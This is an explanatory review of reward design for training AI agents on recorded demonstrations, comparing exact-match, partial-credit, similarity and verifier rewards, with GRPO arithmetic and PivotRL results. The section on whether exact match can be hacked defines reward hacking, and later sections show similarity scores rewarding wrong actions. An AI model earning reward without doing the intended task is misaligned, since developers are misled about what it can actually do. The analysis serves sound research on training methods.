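# Exact-match and verifier-based rewards in agent fine-tuning, and the problem of rejected correct actions

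## How agents are trained from recorded demonstrations

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software. It reads a task, writes an instruction, such as a call to a booking system or a Linux shell command, and receives the software's output. It then writes the next instruction, and continues until it finishes or gives up. Developers usually make an agent by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. The examples often come from logs of an expert doing similar tasks. The expert may be a person but is often a larger model.

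A log records one way of doing each step, and there are usually others. Some methods train the model only to copy the log. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, a rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest rule rewards a step only if it exactly matches the expert's, so a different step that would have worked just as well gets no reward.

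### Trajectories, states and actions

A recorded demonstration is a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions:

`τ = (s_0, a*_0, s_1, a*_1, …, s_T, a*_T)`

The state `s_t` is the whole history up to that point: the task, everything the agent has written, and everything the software has sent back. The action `a*_t` is what the expert did next, and the asterisk marks it as the demonstrated action. An action is one full model output at a decision point, such as a tool call, a shell command, a search step or a message to the user, rather than a single token (one of the word fragments a language model generates in sequence). The notation and this definition of an action follow *PivotRL* (2026), a training method from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley.

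Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The state `s_0` is the request, and the expert's first action opens the test file. The next state, `s_1`, consists of the request, the command that opened the file, and the file's contents. Every later state includes all of this history as text, so a developer can start a model partway through a recording.

One recording yields many training examples. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) turns a solution with N steps into N − 1 partial solutions, each paired with the next step. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to use phone and web interfaces by clicking and typing, gets 81,000 usable steps from about 9,000 trajectories.

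### Three ways to use a recording

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce the demonstrated action. If `π(a | s)` is the probability that the model outputs action `a` in state `s`, SFT minimises

`L = −E[ log π(a* | s) ]`

averaged over all recorded pairs of state and action. The procedure needs no live software and no sampling from the model, so it is cheap. But the loss depends only on the probability of the expert's text. For a given probability of `a*`, the loss is the same whether the rest goes to an equally good command or to gibberish.

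Deng and colleagues argue that SFT imitates too rigidly and overfits long demonstrations when there are few of them. In their test, SFT on 1,000 hard mathematics questions made a 7-billion-parameter model worse. SFT is still a strong baseline for tool calling. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared it with reinforcement learning across six model sizes and three datasets. A parameter-efficient form of SFT scored best in 15 of 18 settings where training and test data came from the same source. Where the sources differed, reinforcement learning led in 29 of 54 settings, by less than a point on average. However, the score measures how often a model reproduces every reference call, so it may undercount good calls that differ from the reference.

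**Turn-level reinforcement learning** also starts from recorded states, but the model generates its own actions. The trainer places the model in `s_t`, samples several candidate next actions, scores each one without playing it out to the end of the task, and moves on to another recorded state. For example, *I2C-GRPO* (2026) trains an agent to investigate alerts about denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline). It scores each candidate action against a checklist, in the recorded context, without continuing the investigation.

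Unlike in SFT, the model gets feedback on actions it would take itself, including mistakes. But its mistakes never affect what it sees next, because every state in training is one the expert reached. Yang and colleagues point out that in real use, small errors compound and lead an agent into situations that differ from the recorded ones.

**Full-episode reinforcement learning** has the model attempt the whole task from the beginning. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters answers questions by searching Wikipedia. An episode ends when the model answers, stops writing, or reaches the limit of ten turns or 8,192 tokens. A program then compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives one reward for the whole episode, with no separate reward for individual searches.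 A reward given once, for the final result, is called an outcome reward.

This removes the need to judge each step, and the agent can take any route that works. However, the environment has to run from start to finish for every attempt. Jayadas and colleagues put the cost of a single training run at $120 to $140 in rented computing, even for a very small model. Deng and colleagues also emphasize the cold-start problem, in which a model that almost never completes a task produces almost no successes to reinforce.

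### Group scores and the KL penalty

Most of the work discussed here uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for either kind of reinforcement learning. It samples a group of G attempts from the same starting point, scores them with rewards `r_1` to `r_G`, and converts each reward into an advantage:

`A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)`

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from changing an attempt's probability.

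If four sampled actions receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded action has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. In this group, training therefore makes an action with zero reward less likely, whatever the reason for the zero.

If all four rewards are 0, the mean and every numerator are 0, so every advantage is 0 too. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Four rewards of 1 also give advantages of 0. GRPO's training signal comes only from reward differences within a group, so a group with identical rewards provides none, even if all of its actions were wrong or all were excellent. Trainers often discard such groups. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, a project on very small tool-calling models, drop them from each batch, and Deng and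 colleagues keep sampling until they have a full batch of groups whose rewards vary enough.

The choice of reward affects how often every answer in a group gets the same score. Jayadas and colleagues tried three ways of scoring final answers. The all-or-nothing version, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, performed worst under every random seed when they compared runs over the same training length. Uniform scores within groups are the likely cause, though the ranking alone does not establish this.

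GRPO is usually combined with a KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, normally from before reinforcement learning began, and penalizes the model in training for assigning probabilities that differ from the copy's. The model can still change its behaviour if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. A weight, β, scales the penalty. Jayadas and colleagues and Laskar and colleagues both set it to 0.001, which is light, and Yang and colleagues note that many recent pipelines set it to zero.

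### Two rewards for a single action

In turn-level training, everything hangs on how the trainer scores a sampled action. The exact-match reward is

`r = 1[a = a*]`

where the bracket notation means 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The model earns the reward only by producing the demonstrated action. The verifier-based reward is

`r = 1[a in M(s)]`

where `M(s)` is the set of acceptable actions in state `s`: all those that would serve the task at that point as well as the demonstrated one. Nobody can write that set out in full, so a verifier has to decide membership case by case. The verifier may be a program, a fixed rule or another language model.

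A verifier can fail to reward a correct action or result (a false rejection) or reward a wrong one (a false acceptance). Exact matching is a very strict verifier, and almost all of its errors are false rejections. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, meaning that a match is reliable evidence that the action was valid, but a mismatch may be either a blunder or a different good choice. Relying on a match also assumes that the expert was right, but Yang and colleagues' source recordings contained wrong action types and misplaced clicks. Their filters cut 170,000 steps to 81,000, though some of the discarded steps were only doubtful.

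The miss rate is the share of verifier-accepted actions that exact matching rejects. If a verifier accepts five of eight sampled actions, and two of those five are identical to the expert's, exact matching rejects the other three and the miss rate is 60%. Because the rate counts every action the verifier accepts as correct, a lax verifier inflates it. The rate also depends on the model that produced the samples, since a model that already copies the expert closely will seldom produce a different action.

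### Three running examples

The table gives one case from each of three domains. In the first row, SITE stands for the web address that the user supplied.

| Domain | Demonstrated action | Acceptable alternative | Wrong action that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `check_wordpress(url=SITE, user_agent="Mozilla/5.0")` | `check_wordpress(url=SITE)` | The demonstrated call with one letter of SITE mistyped |
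| Shell command | `ls -R /dirpath` | `find /dirpath -print` | `ls -r /dirpath` |
| Search query | "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize year" | "Sydney Opera House architect wins Pritzker" | "Renzo Piano Pritzker Prize year" |

In an example from Ni and colleagues, a user asks whether a website runs WordPress, and the recorded tool call includes a user agent setting that the tool would have filled in by default. Leaving it out doesn't affect the result, but a binary match reward gives the shorter call 0. The order of the arguments doesn't affect the result either. Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the standard by Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of names and values. A comparison of raw text would still reject a call with the same arguments in a different order.

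Some of these mismatches are easy to fix. Laskar and colleagues normalise values before comparing them, so that the number 5 equals the text "5" and capital letters do not matter. Their method would also match another call in Ni and colleagues' collection, which gives the label sheet size as "a4" where the record has "A4", but it would not fill in a missing default value.

Ignoring capitalization fixes false rejections in one domain, but it would cause false acceptances in the shell. `ls -R` lists a folder and everything in its subfolders, while `ls -r` lists only the top level, in reverse order. A checker that ignored capitalization would treat the two as the same command.

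The good alternative uses a different program, `find`, and shares only the folder's path with the expert's command. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), a report on a contest in translating English into shell commands, gives both commands, and a third using `tree`, as ways to list all the files under a folder. They list the same files only if none are hidden, and they format the output differently. The report adds that no general procedure can decide whether two shell commands are equivalent. One can run both in an isolated environment and compare the results, but side effects are hard to measure and the results depend on the test folder. If it has no subfolders, `ls -r` lists the same files as `ls -R`. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025), both commands are also run, but a language model then sees the task, the commands and their outputs, and judges whether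 the candidate command completes the task.

The search example is invented. The agent has to find out when the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, and both good queries lead to a page about Utzon's award. The bad query keeps the expert's wording but swaps in another prizewinner. Whether a query is acceptable depends on what the search engine returns, so reading the query is not enough to judge it. Recent work on search therefore scores queries by their results. *QREF* (2026) runs the queries and checks whether the results contain the names and facts needed at that step. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho et al., 2026) rewards a rewritten query solely on the ranking of passages it produces, without comparing it to a reference rewrite.

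### Matching as a proxy

A developer wants an agent to take steps that advance the task. Exact match instead rewards steps that agree with a recording, which a program can check. This makes it a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. A verifier's verdict is also a proxy, but it has different errors and takes more resources to produce.

Researchers have responded to this problem in four ways. Some still reward agreement with the demonstration, sometimes with partial credit for a near match, because this signal is easy to obtain from any recording. *PivotRL* rewards any action that a verifier finds acceptable at that point. Yang and colleagues keep the match as the test but penalize actions that fail it less, since some of those actions are correct. *StateForge* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, rewards only the outcome by checking the changes left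 at the end of an episode, regardless of which calls produced them.

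## The case for rewarding a match with the demonstration

Developers who reward a model for matching an expert's recorded actions usually do so because the alternatives take more work and computing. To test whether a proposed booking call or code fix works, they have to build a copy of the booking system or software project, keep it running throughout training, and execute every attempt in it. Comparing an action with the expert's needs only the recording and a few lines of code. A match also reliably indicates a correct action whenever the expert was right. Since the target never changes, the model has few ways to earn the reward without doing what the expert did.

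*SpaceTools* (2025), a project on spatial reasoning with tools, describes the usual approach as a baseline for its own method. Its developers recorded Anthropic's Claude using tools and made each recorded turn a separate exercise. On a tool-call turn, the model earns 1 if its output has the required format and the tool name and all arguments match the record, and 0 otherwise. No tool runs during training.

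The resources needed to check actions matter most in software engineering. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to fix bugs in real projects. They chose not to run the fixes during training because execution takes substantial resources and few projects come ready to run. Deng and colleagues add that slow feedback and slow checking of fixes have held back full-episode training in this field.

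### The claim that exact match cannot be hacked

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe exact match with a reference answer as "unhackable", a view they credit to earlier research. In one experiment, they trained a reward model (a language model that learns to score outputs) and froze it before reinforcement learning began. It was accurate at first, but became less so as the model in training produced solutions unlike those the reward model had learned from. A string comparison isn't learned from examples, so it cannot deteriorate in this way.

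However, Cui and colleagues apply exact match to the final answers of mathematics problems, which typically have one right value, and score code by the share of tests it passes. *VeriGate* (2026), a training method for mathematical and other reasoning, describes outcome rewards as difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy. For an agent's actions, exact match is only as trustworthy as the recorded demonstration, so the model also earns the reward for copying the expert's mistakes.

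With that exception, exact match does what its supporters want, because it rewards only actions the expert took. But many methods that compare actions with a demonstration use looser comparisons, which can reward actions the expert did not take.

### Degrees of matching

The strictest comparison requires the two actions to match character for character. A normalised comparison first removes differences the designer knows are harmless, such as the order of arguments in a tool call. A field-by-field comparison splits the action into parts, such as the tool name and each argument, and checks them separately, as Yang and colleagues do for actions on phone and web interfaces. The designer can then require every field to match or give credit for each one that does. Graded similarity measures how much text the two actions share, without regard to fields.

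The agent that checks whether a site runs WordPress but leaves out the default user agent gets 0 under the first two comparisons. It gets partial credit under graded similarity, and either 0 or partial credit under field-by-field matching, depending on the designer's choice.

### Partial credit for a tool call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a field-by-field reward that many later projects have borrowed. It has four parts:

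- **Format:** 1 if the required sections of the output appear in the right order, otherwise 0.
- **Tool names:** the number of tool names that the model's and the expert's calls have in common, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio for the names of the arguments, calculated for each expert call and added up.
- **Parameter values:** one point for each of the expert's arguments whose value the model reproduces exactly.

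If a turn contains several calls, the program pairs the model's calls with the expert's in whichever way gives the highest total. It then rescales the sum of the last three parts:

`R_correct = 6 × (total / S_max) − 3`

`S_max` is the highest possible total, which is 1 plus the number of expert calls plus the number of expert arguments. The result lies between −3 and 3, and adding the format point gives a maximum of 4.

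The WordPress example has one expert call with two arguments, so `S_max` is 4. Applying the formulas to the three versions of the call gives these scores:

| | Demonstrated call | Default user agent left out | One letter of SITE mistyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter names | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parameter values | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, out of 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| `R_correct` | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
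| Reward with format point | 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The shorter call works, and partial credit lifts it well above the minimum. But the call that checks the wrong site earns more, because its fatal typing error loses credit for only one value, while leaving out a harmless argument loses credit for both the argument's name and its value.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether partial credit helps training. They compared their reward with three stricter versions and measured accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling.

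| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, as above | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Names all-or-nothing, values scored singly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Each call's arguments all-or-nothing | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| The whole set of calls all-or-nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

Partial credit came first for all three models, but its lead over the strictest reward ranged from 1.6 to 9.5 points, and the reason for the lead varied. The smallest Qwen model was nearly as good at basic calls when trained on the strictest reward, but it recognized only 12% of the cases where no available tool suited the request, against 56% with partial credit. The Llama model trained on the strictest reward was equally good at spotting unsuitable tools but scored 22 points lower on basic calls. These are 2025 results on small models, and they don't point to a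 single mechanism.

Qian and colleagues provide better evidence that a model trained on matches need not merely copy. They gave their models a search tool and a set of questions, and scored only the final answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 72.0% correctly after training on matches, compared with 69.6% before. With SFT on the same 4,000 examples instead, it answered 30.4% correctly.

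### What later tool-use work has done with the design

Several projects have reused this reward almost unchanged, including *ToolSample* (2025), a method for choosing training examples, and *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which applies the design to a model of more than a hundred billion parameters. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) uses the same formulas. Laskar and colleagues keep the idea but change the weights, giving 0.2 for output that a program can read, 0.3 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments, and subtracting 0.1 for each surplus call.

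Others disagree about how strict the reward should be. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward and reports better results than earlier models on three benchmarks. *MATCH* (2026), in its review of the field, describes Tool-Zero, a system that changes the strictness as training proceeds.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes training in live environments, where a program can check whether calls execute, but it still includes a bonus for matching the expert's tool names and argument values. It checks the values because another part of the reward gives full credit to calls with the right argument names and the wrong values.

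*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) multiplies the parts of the correctness score instead of adding them, because adding lets good arguments make up for a wrong tool. With multiplication, an invented tool name reduces the score to zero. On 500 queries to a financial assistant, the model trained with the multiplied score completed 88% of tasks, compared with 80% for the added score and 82% for a reward based only on success or failure.

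This suggests that partial credit can be worse than none if improving on one part makes another worse. But the benchmark is private, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because Liu measured the accuracy of arguments by running the calls in a test copy of the company's systems.

### Turning a long plan into single steps

Another worry is that an agent trained to match the demonstration one step at a time might still fail to finish the task. *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a theorem and an experiment at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories.

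The argument for rewarding a match with the demonstration assumes that each task has a single shortest successful trajectory and that the expert follows it. At every state, only the expert's action keeps the agent on that route. The chance of finishing in the fewest possible steps is therefore the product of the chances of matching the expert at each step. An agent that matches 90% of the time completes a ten-step task by the shortest route about 35% of the time. Raising the match rate to 95% increases that to about 60%.

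The theorem compares the agent before and after training:

`P_trained ≥ P_before − 4δ × (steps remaining)`

`P` is the probability of finishing in the fewest steps, and `δ` limits how much a model's action probabilities can differ between a state it encounters in use and a similar state from training. The theorem thus limits how much worse the agent can become, but does not guarantee improvement. The bound is also weak for long tasks. With 23 steps remaining, its right-hand side is zero or less once `δ` exceeds about 0.011, so it provides no information.

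The experiment by Hu and colleagues is more encouraging. It used a simulated kitchen with three recipes. For each recipe, they collected about 100 successful trajectories from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only the shortest. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT and then with GRPO, using a reward weighted 90% on exact match and 10% on format. They tested it three times on ten new kitchen layouts per recipe.

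| Recipe (maximum steps) | 70B expert | 1.5B after SFT | 1.5B after SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger (10) | 53% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger (15) | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Double cheeseburger (23) | 20% | 13% | 30% |

The small model outperformed its much larger teacher on two recipes, probably because it learned only from the teacher's best runs. The test used only ten layouts, so the narrower gaps may be noise, but the gain over SFT on the burger task is large.

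Bad demonstrations lowered the success rate. Hu and colleagues replaced the expert's action with a worse one in some of the recorded states, while making sure the task still succeeded. Success on the burger task fell from 73% to 67% when they replaced the action in 10% of the states, to 56% at 30%, and to 50% at 50%.

The kitchen suits exact match unusually well. The agent picks from a list of valid actions, so it cannot lose the reward by wording a good action differently, and keeping only the shortest trajectories removes detours. Hu and colleagues say their experiment satisfies the assumption of a single best trajectory, but selecting for length would not guarantee this on its own. If a cook could either fry the patty first or slice the lettuce first and finish in the same number of steps, there would be two shortest trajectories, and exact match would reject one of them.

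### Rewarding similar text

Graded similarity needs no list of fields, so it works on any kind of action. Deng and colleagues, at Google, use this formula:

`R = 2M / T`

`T` is the combined length of the model's action and the expert's. `M` is the length of the text they share. A standard Python function finds this text by locating the longest common block, then searching for more matches on either side. Badly formatted output receives a reward of −1. The model writes out its reasoning before acting, but the formula scores only the action, so the reasoning can differ from the expert's.

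On competition mathematics, this similarity reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.6% to 27.6%, while training on final answers alone left it at 24.5%. Training with the similarity reward first and then on final answers gave 28.3%. Most of the gain depended on discarding groups whose rewards were nearly uniform. Without that filter, the average was 24.7%.

Deng and colleagues then used the method to train coding agents on 134,000 steps from 5,000 successful Claude trajectories. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Given the files that needed editing, their model fixed 14.8% of the issues, compared with 8.4% for an SFT model built from the same base. The SFT model came from an earlier project with different training data, so the difference does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

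Wei and colleagues apply the same similarity function to a larger unit, comparing all of the model's code changes for a bug with the changes that the project's developers accepted. With the relevant files supplied and one attempt per issue, their 70-billion-parameter model fixed 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 29.6% for an SFT version. Their headline result of 41.0% did rely on running code, because the system generated 500 candidate fixes for each issue and used tests to choose among them.

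Another version, trained with exact match, still had an average reward close to zero when training ended. Real fixes vary so much that the model hardly ever reproduced the accepted one. For actions this long, a model may learn very little from exact match, even if the reward is reliable and takes little compute.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity has a related fault, because it may discourage the model from exploring fixes that look different but work equally well. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, used software projects that were already set up to run and scored each fix by running tests.

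### Which false rejections partial credit softens

Partial credit helps when a good action shares most of its fields or text with the expert's, as when the agent omits a default setting or formats a date differently. It helps little when the agent takes a different approach. Qian and colleagues' reward gives −2 to a well-formatted call to a different tool with different arguments, even if the call would do the job perfectly.

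The shell and search examples show how far similarity can mislead. These are the scores that `2M / T` gives when applied character by character:

| Demonstrated action | Acceptable alternative | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -R /dirpath` | `find /dirpath -print`: 0.53 | `ls -r /dirpath`: 0.93 |
| "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize year" | "Sydney Opera House architect wins Pritzker": 0.31 | "Renzo Piano Pritzker Prize year": 0.79 |

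In both rows, the wrong action scores far higher than the good one. Exact match would give both actions 0. Partial credit therefore reduces false rejections but introduces some false acceptances, and the claim that matching cannot be hacked no longer holds.

GRPO also limits how much partial credit can reduce the penalty for a rejected action, because it scores each action relative to its group. Suppose the model samples four WordPress calls. One is the shorter call, which gets a reward of 1.75, and the other three use the wrong tool and get −2 each. The shorter call then has an advantage of +1.73. Exact match would have given all four the same reward, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

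But if the other three calls match the demonstration and receive rewards of 4, the shorter call's advantage is −1.73, the same as under exact match, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the partial credit. Partial credit therefore helps a good alternative mainly while the model is still making worse mistakes. Once the model usually copies the expert, the alternative can again receive the full penalty.

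### When there is only one correct action

If the set of acceptable actions `M(s)` contains only the demonstrated action, then `1[a = a*]` and `1[a in M(s)]` are the same reward. Exact match then makes no errors, and a more elaborate verifier could only add computation and mistakes.

Some tasks come close to this condition. For example, a user may ask for the status of order 4417 when only one tool can look up orders and its only argument is the order number. Designers can bring a task closer by normalising harmless differences or by offering a fixed list of actions, as in the simulated kitchen. Deng and colleagues found that their mathematics results improved when they told the model the title of the expert's next step, perhaps partly because a title narrows the range of reasonable answers.

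We would have to measure how often real tasks meet the condition, but many clearly do not, even simple ones like listing the files in a folder.

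## Rewarding any acceptable action

When a task allows several good next steps, a trainer can check whether the model's action would work instead of whether it matches the expert's. *PivotRL*, which researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley published in March 2026, describes a turn-level method that does this with recorded agent trajectories. The method rewards any action that a verifier accepts and trains only on turns where the model's attempts get mixed results.

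The researchers had first tried exact match and tested it on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company by talking to simulated customers and calling tools. The model scored 57.34% after training with exact match, slightly below the 58.44% it reached after SFT on the same recordings. They attribute this partly to exact match rejecting good actions that differ from the recording. They also found that, in conversational and software tasks, 71% of randomly chosen turns produced groups in which every action succeeded or every action failed, and such groups have no effect under GRPO.

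### Choosing turns with mixed results

PivotRL cuts every recorded trajectory at the points where the expert acted, and treats each point as a candidate for training. Before training begins, a frozen copy of the model, usually the version that training will start from, samples K actions in each candidate state. The verifier gives each action a reward of 1 or 0, and the trainer computes the mean and variance:

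`μ(s) = (r_1 + … + r_K) / K`

`σ²(s) = ((r_1 − μ)² + … + (r_K − μ)²) / K`

When every reward is 1 or 0, the variance `σ²` equals `μ(1 − μ)`. The trainer keeps a turn as a "pivot" if `σ² > 0` and `μ < λ`, where λ is a difficulty threshold.

Suppose the expert typed `ls -R /dirpath` at a given turn, K is 8 and λ is 0.6. If the verifier accepts three of the eight sampled commands, the mean is 0.375 and the variance is about 0.23, so the trainer keeps the turn. If it accepts none, the variance is zero and the trainer drops the turn. If it accepts seven, the results are mixed, but the mean is 0.875, so the trainer drops the turn as too easy.

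*PivotRL* does not give the values of K and λ that the researchers used. NVIDIA's *Nemo Gym Pivot Datasets*, a guide to building training sets for the method, recommends at least eight samples per candidate. When candidates are plentiful, it advises dropping the easiest first.

A theorem in *PivotRL* supports the variance rule. In an idealized version of the update, with the KL penalty's weight held constant, the strength of GRPO's signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is highest when half the actions succeed. But the theorem does not explain the preference for hard turns, since success rates of 30% and 70% give the same variance. The likely reason is that success rates rise during training, so a turn at 30% first moves towards 50% and becomes more informative, while a turn at 70% moves towards 100% and becomes less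 so. This fits the experiments, in which the variance of the rewards collapsed quickly when the trainer picked turns at random and lasted longer with pivots.

The filter will also discard some turns that the model could have learned from. If the starting model finds an acceptable action only 5% of the time, all eight samples will fail about two times in three, and the trainer will drop the turn. The frozen model's results also go out of date as training proceeds, because the frozen model does not improve. The researchers leave profiling during training to future work. Deng and colleagues already do something similar by sampling until a batch contains enough groups with varied rewards.

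### Training on the pivots

At each step, the trainer picks a batch of pivots and applies GRPO with a KL penalty, using the verifier's outputs as rewards. Scoring an action may require running it briefly.

Suppose a group consists of `ls -R /dirpath`, `find /dirpath -print`, `ls -r /dirpath` and `ls /dirpath`, and the first is the expert's command. Under exact match the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so `find` has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If a verifier accepts both commands that list the subfolders' contents, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two good commands have advantages of +1 and the two bad ones −1, so training favours `find` as much as the expert's command.

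### What the verifiers check

In *PivotRL*'s equations, the verifier checks whether an action belongs to `M(s)`, the set of acceptable actions. The verifiers used in the experiments were cruder, and the paper describes only two of them.

| Domain | Source of the expert trajectories | What the verifier checks | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tool use | Synthetic conversations | Not stated | 281,774 trajectories before filtering |
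| Terminal | Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 | Format, text similarity, and a language model's judgement | About 20,000 turns |
| Software engineering | MiniMax-M2.5 | Tool name only | 87,718 turns |
| Web search | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not stated | 13,215 turns |

For terminal commands, the verifier checks that the output has the required format and measures how similar the command's normalised text is to the expert's. A language model also judges whether the two commands are interchangeable, taking into account their immediate effects. Such a judge can recognise `find /dirpath -print` as a substitute for `ls -R /dirpath`, although they share little text.

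*PivotRL* does not explain how these checks combine. If high similarity earned the reward without the judge's approval, `ls -r /dirpath` would probably pass too. The judge's contribution is also unclear, because the paper's conclusion lists language-model judges as future work. NVIDIA has since published several versions of a terminal verifier in NeMo Gym, its library of training environments. One uses text similarity alone, and two others give the judge different instructions.

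Even a perfect judge of this kind would accept fewer actions than `M(s)` contains, because it accepts only commands that could replace the expert's. For example, an expert might start repairing a failing test by opening the test file. Running the test and reading the error message is an equally sensible start, but the judge would reject it because its immediate effect is different.

In software engineering, the verifier compares only the name of the tool. If the expert's next call opens a file, the model earns the reward for opening any file. This prevents false rejections caused by differences in arguments, but it also leads to many false acceptances. The verifier still rejects a good action that uses another tool, such as searching for the faulty function when the expert opened the file directly. The researchers describe the signal as deliberately coarse. They wanted it to teach the model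 which kind of operation comes next, and relied on the benchmark to measure the quality of the final fix.

The omission matters most for conversational tool use, where an action may be a message to the customer, a tool call or both, and where the researchers ran their ablation. NVIDIA's public software gives the best indication of what they did:

- NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of NeMo Gym's contents, gives "argument comparison" as the verification method for PivotRL-style training in conversation, software and search.
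- NVIDIA's summary of the conversational data calls the exercise "behavior cloning per step". Behaviour cloning is another name for imitating demonstrations.
- In the dataset guide, NVIDIA specifies a single expected action for each turn, either one call or one message, and tells builders to leave out turns with several calls. A "word count similarity" threshold is the main control over how closely text arguments must match.

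The public version may differ from the one used for the published results, although *PivotRL* says its conversational environment is part of NeMo Gym. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large model trained partly with PivotRL, is consistent with the public version. It describes a reward that matches the model's action to the expert's and gives credit for similar actions. So in conversation and search, PivotRL probably used a looser match with the demonstration rather than an independent test of whether the action would work.

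A looser match has the same weakness as the similarity scores discussed earlier. The good query "Sydney Opera House architect wins Pritzker" shares one word with the expert's "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize year", while the wrong query "Renzo Piano Pritzker Prize year" shares three. No threshold based on shared words would accept the good query and reject the wrong one.

### Results compared with supervised fine-tuning

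The researchers started every run from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and trained it on one domain at a time. They also ran SFT on each domain with the same starting model, prompts and expert trajectories. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and BrowseComp tests them on questions that require persistent web searching.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
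|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 44.35% | 58.44% | 63.81% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.42% | 13.75% | 20.00% |
| BrowseComp | 2.50% | 1.50% | 11.30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.07% | 37.40% | 32.67% |

PivotRL did better than SFT on three of the four benchmarks and improved on the starting model by an average of 14.11 points, compared with 9.94 for SFT. The contrast was sharpest on BrowseComp, where SFT slightly lowered the starting model's score and PivotRL more than quadrupled it.

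SFT scored 4.73 points higher in software engineering, which has the coarsest verifier that *PivotRL* describes. SFT trains the model on the whole call, including the file path and the text of each edit, while a reward based on tool names reflects neither. That could explain the gap, but *PivotRL* does not report a run with a stricter verifier on the same data, which would test this explanation.

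The table also does not isolate the effect of the reward. PivotRL selected the turns it trained on, and there was no SFT run restricted to the same turns. Each score is the best that a run reached during training, which tends to favor runs whose scores fluctuate, and the paper gives no margins of error. Such fluctuations could explain a lead of two or three points, but are unlikely to explain the lead of nearly ten points on BrowseComp.

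### Effects on unrelated skills

Fine-tuning for one kind of task often damages a model's other abilities. To measure this, the researchers tested every trained model on eight unrelated benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, instruction following and translation. Averaged over the four training runs, scores fell by 9.83 points after SFT and rose by 0.21 after PivotRL. No score fell by more than 3.12 points after PivotRL.

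Most of the damage from SFT comes from the run trained on terminal commands, which lowered the model's score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 86.04% to 21.56%. The breakdown below uses the individual scores in *PivotRL* to average seven benchmarks for each run, leaving out the eighth, translation.

| Domain used for SFT | Average change on seven unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|
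| Conversational tool use | −4.2 points |
| Software engineering | −6.1 points |
| Terminal | −29.1 points |
| Web search | 0.0 points |

Without the terminal run, the average loss from SFT is about 3.4 points. PivotRL still does better, but the headline figure overstates the loss a developer should expect from SFT in a typical domain. The severe collapse in the terminal run may reflect something unusual about those recordings or the training settings.

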